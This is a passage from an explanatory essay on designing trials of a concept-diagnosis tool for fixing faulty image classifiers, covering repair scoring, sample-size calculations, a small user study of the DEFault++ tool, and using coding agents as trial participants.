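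The trial should include natural faults as well as planted ones. For a natural fault, researchers have no sound version of the model to compare with, so they can't calculate a repair score. They can still compare the groups' accuracy on new images of the kind that failed. They also can't be certain of the true cause, so they could omit the "true cause" group for these faults or give it a cause they had confirmed with matched photographs.

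Nobody should tell participants what the fault is or hint at its type, since a hint made a large difference in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The tool's list of concepts can also be a hint, for example if researchers add "hospital tag" to it because they planted a hospital tag in the images. People who don't know the faults should therefore write the list.

Some tasks should need no repair to the model. In a husky trial, these could be mislabelled photographs, where the developer should correct the label and leave the model alone. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) included a similar check when testing a coding agent on faulty vision models. The test also included 21 models with no fault, and the agent left all of them unchanged.

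Li and colleagues also compared the agent with automatic repairs. A script they wrote with knowledge of the kinds of fault involved repaired 30 of 48 models, and the agent repaired 33. On five kinds of fault that the script didn't cover, the script repaired 4 of 15 models and the agent repaired all 15. A trial of concept diagnosis could include a similar control by running an automatic method, such as Learning from Failure from section eight, on every faulty model. If the automatic method does as well as developers with the tool, there is little reason for developers to spend time on a diagnosis.

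### What counts as a better repair

Researchers should score each repaired model on photographs that participants haven't seen. They should exclude the photograph the model originally misclassified, because a developer could correct that error by adding the photograph to the training set. The new photographs should include huskies in snow, wolves in snow and a large sample of everything else.

A repair can easily cause more errors than it corrects. Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs show huskies in snow, and the model mislabels 120 of these. If a repair corrects 80 of the 120 but causes new errors on 1% of the other 9,800 photographs, it adds 98 errors, and the model makes 18 more mistakes than before. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so the researchers should set a limit on new errors before the trial starts.

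A trial would also have to measure time and cost. A tool that leads to the same repairs in half the time is useful even if its lift is zero. The measurement should include the work of preparing the tool. Abid and colleagues' concept library needed 34,000 examples in all, though a company that repairs many models can spread that work over all of them.

The time limit can also change the result. On nine of Faro and colleagues' problems, the model Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours. A tool might give developers a large advantage in a short session and none in a long one, so a trial should use a realistic limit or compare several.

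Participants in every group should also write down what they think the cause is before starting the repair. Rachum and colleagues don't plan to make this a main measure because they expect judgements of it to be subjective, but it is fairly easy to tell whether someone named a planted concept. Without a written diagnosis, researchers can't distinguish a developer who misunderstood the fault from one who understood it and failed to fix it. Faro and colleagues found many failures of the second kind. Their agents usually located the planted bugs but often undid a correct edit because the score had not yet improved.

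In Li and colleagues' experiments, a correct diagnosis led to a repair in 115 of 124 runs, and a wrong diagnosis in none of 13. The faults included swapped colour channels and rotated images, which an agent can usually reverse with a calculation once it has identified them. The link between diagnosis and repair is probably weaker for learned shortcuts, because no calculation removes, for example, a network's reliance on snow while leaving everything else intact.

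### How many participants

The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the usual formula for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive in 5% of trials when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size.

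For a rise from 40% to 60%, the top of the fraction is (1.386 + 0.582)² = 3.87 and the bottom is 0.2² = 0.04, so n is 97. Five groups would need 485 people. Detecting the difference between a random concept (52%) and the tool (60%) in the example above would take about 600 people per group. This is a serious obstacle, because only that comparison shows whether the content of the diagnosis matters.

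Giving each participant several models to repair reduces the number of people needed. If each person repairs four models and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, each person's four results provide as much information as 2.5 results from different people. About 39 people per group would then be enough to detect the rise from 40% to 60%.

The trial also needs to include many different faults. If all 485 people repaired the same husky classifier, the trial could provide strong evidence that the tool helps with that classifier, but little evidence that it helps with models that classify X-rays or restaurant reviews.

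### A small study of choosing repairs

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a trial. It tests DEFault++, a tool that diagnoses programming mistakes rather than concepts in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. DEFault++ uses measurements taken during training to identify a faulty component and the cause within it, such as an error in the part that stores earlier words.

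Twenty-one people, mostly graduate students and research assistants, read descriptions of four real faults and chose a repair for each. Each person had the tool's diagnosis for two faults and only the ordinary logs and results for the other two. The diagnosis always named the right component but gave the wrong cause for three of the four faults.

| Fault | Cause shown | Correct without the diagnosis | Correct with the diagnosis |
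| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which words the model can attend to | right | 8 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Positions of words | wrong | 4 of 9 | 10 of 12 |
| Storage of earlier words | wrong | 7 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Which layers use local attention | wrong | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |
| All | – | 24 of 42 (57%) | 35 of 42 (83%) |

This is a large difference. A trial would need about 47 people per group to detect one of that size reliably if each person made a single choice. Jahan and colleagues treat the difference as an estimate and don't test its significance.

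Surprisingly, diagnoses that gave the wrong cause seemed to help. For the three faults with such a diagnosis, participants chose correctly in 16 of 30 cases without it (53%) and 26 of 33 with it (79%). Jahan and colleagues suggest that knowing the right component was enough to guide people. That is plausible, but the component's name may also have matched words in the correct answer, and any diagnosis might have made people read more carefully. A group given randomly chosen diagnoses would have helped to separate these explanations.

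Conditions in the study were also more favorable to the tool than everyday use would be. In a separate test on 11 real faults, DEFault++ identified the right component for eight and the right cause for four. It failed to detect two of the others, and the last one caused a crash before the tool could take its measurements. The tool would therefore sometimes report no fault in a faulty model, which never happened in the study. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and similar confidence in a mistaken report of no fault could waste a lot of time.

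Participants selected a repair but didn't carry it out, so the study didn't measure how well a repaired model would work or what else the repair would change. They also estimated their own working time. The design is a good way to test whether people understand a diagnosis, and it takes far fewer resources than a full trial.

### Coding agents as participants

Replacing the developers with coding agents would make a large trial affordable. Faro and colleagues' main experiment had about 1,600 runs and cost about $4,000, or $2.50 per run. At that price, 485 runs would cost about $1,200, though retraining large image classifiers would add to this. *AuditBench* did 16 runs for each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools, which would have been impractical with people.

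However, 97 runs of one agent are not equivalent to 97 developers, because they give a precise estimate of only that agent's performance, and agents differ widely. Among Faro and colleagues' 19 models, the average share of lost performance recovered ranged from 3.9% to 80%. A trial should therefore use several agents and report the tool's lift for each.

Agents are also trained on the research literature. A coding agent that has to explain why a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf may well suggest snow as the cause without examining the model, because the example is famous. Rachum and colleagues propose first asking the agent for a diagnosis from a description of the problem alone. If it answers correctly, the researchers need a less familiar fault, such as a classifier that recognises teapots by the tablecloth.

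The comparison with no tool is also harder to define for an agent, because the agent may build its own version of the tool by writing a program that edits photographs and measures the effects. A trial that forbids this would show whether information about concept effects is useful, while a trial that allows it would show whether the finished tool is better than what the agent can build. The second question matters more to someone deciding whether to buy the tool.

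Results for agents may not carry over to people. A language model may use a table of 170 numbers well, but a person would find it unreadable and may learn more from a pair of photographs. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's verdicts with those of about 12 experienced programmers. They also argue that a method that fails to help an agent is unlikely to help a person. That argument seems doubtful when the agent hardly needs help. Without an explanation tool, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in Faro and colleagues' test, recovered 96.5% of the lost performance on image classifiers, so a tool could have added very little for that agent and still been valuable to a person.

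The faults behind that score differ from those concept diagnosis is meant to find. Faro and colleagues created bugs by moving or reordering weights the network had already learned, so an exact repair always existed. A network that has learned to recognise wolves by snow may never have learned much about wolves, and repairing it may require new photographs. The result is a good reason to expect agents without the tool to perform well, but it doesn't prove that they can already repair learned shortcuts.

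Coding agents are also potential users. If agents do most of a company's debugging, a tool that helps them is worth having even if people can't use it. But the results of a trial with agents may soon be out of date. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one of Faro and colleagues' 42 problems, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, solved 30 or 31. A tool that helped agents a lot in the summer could have barely helped the best ones by the end of the year, so researchers would have to repeat the trial as new models appear.
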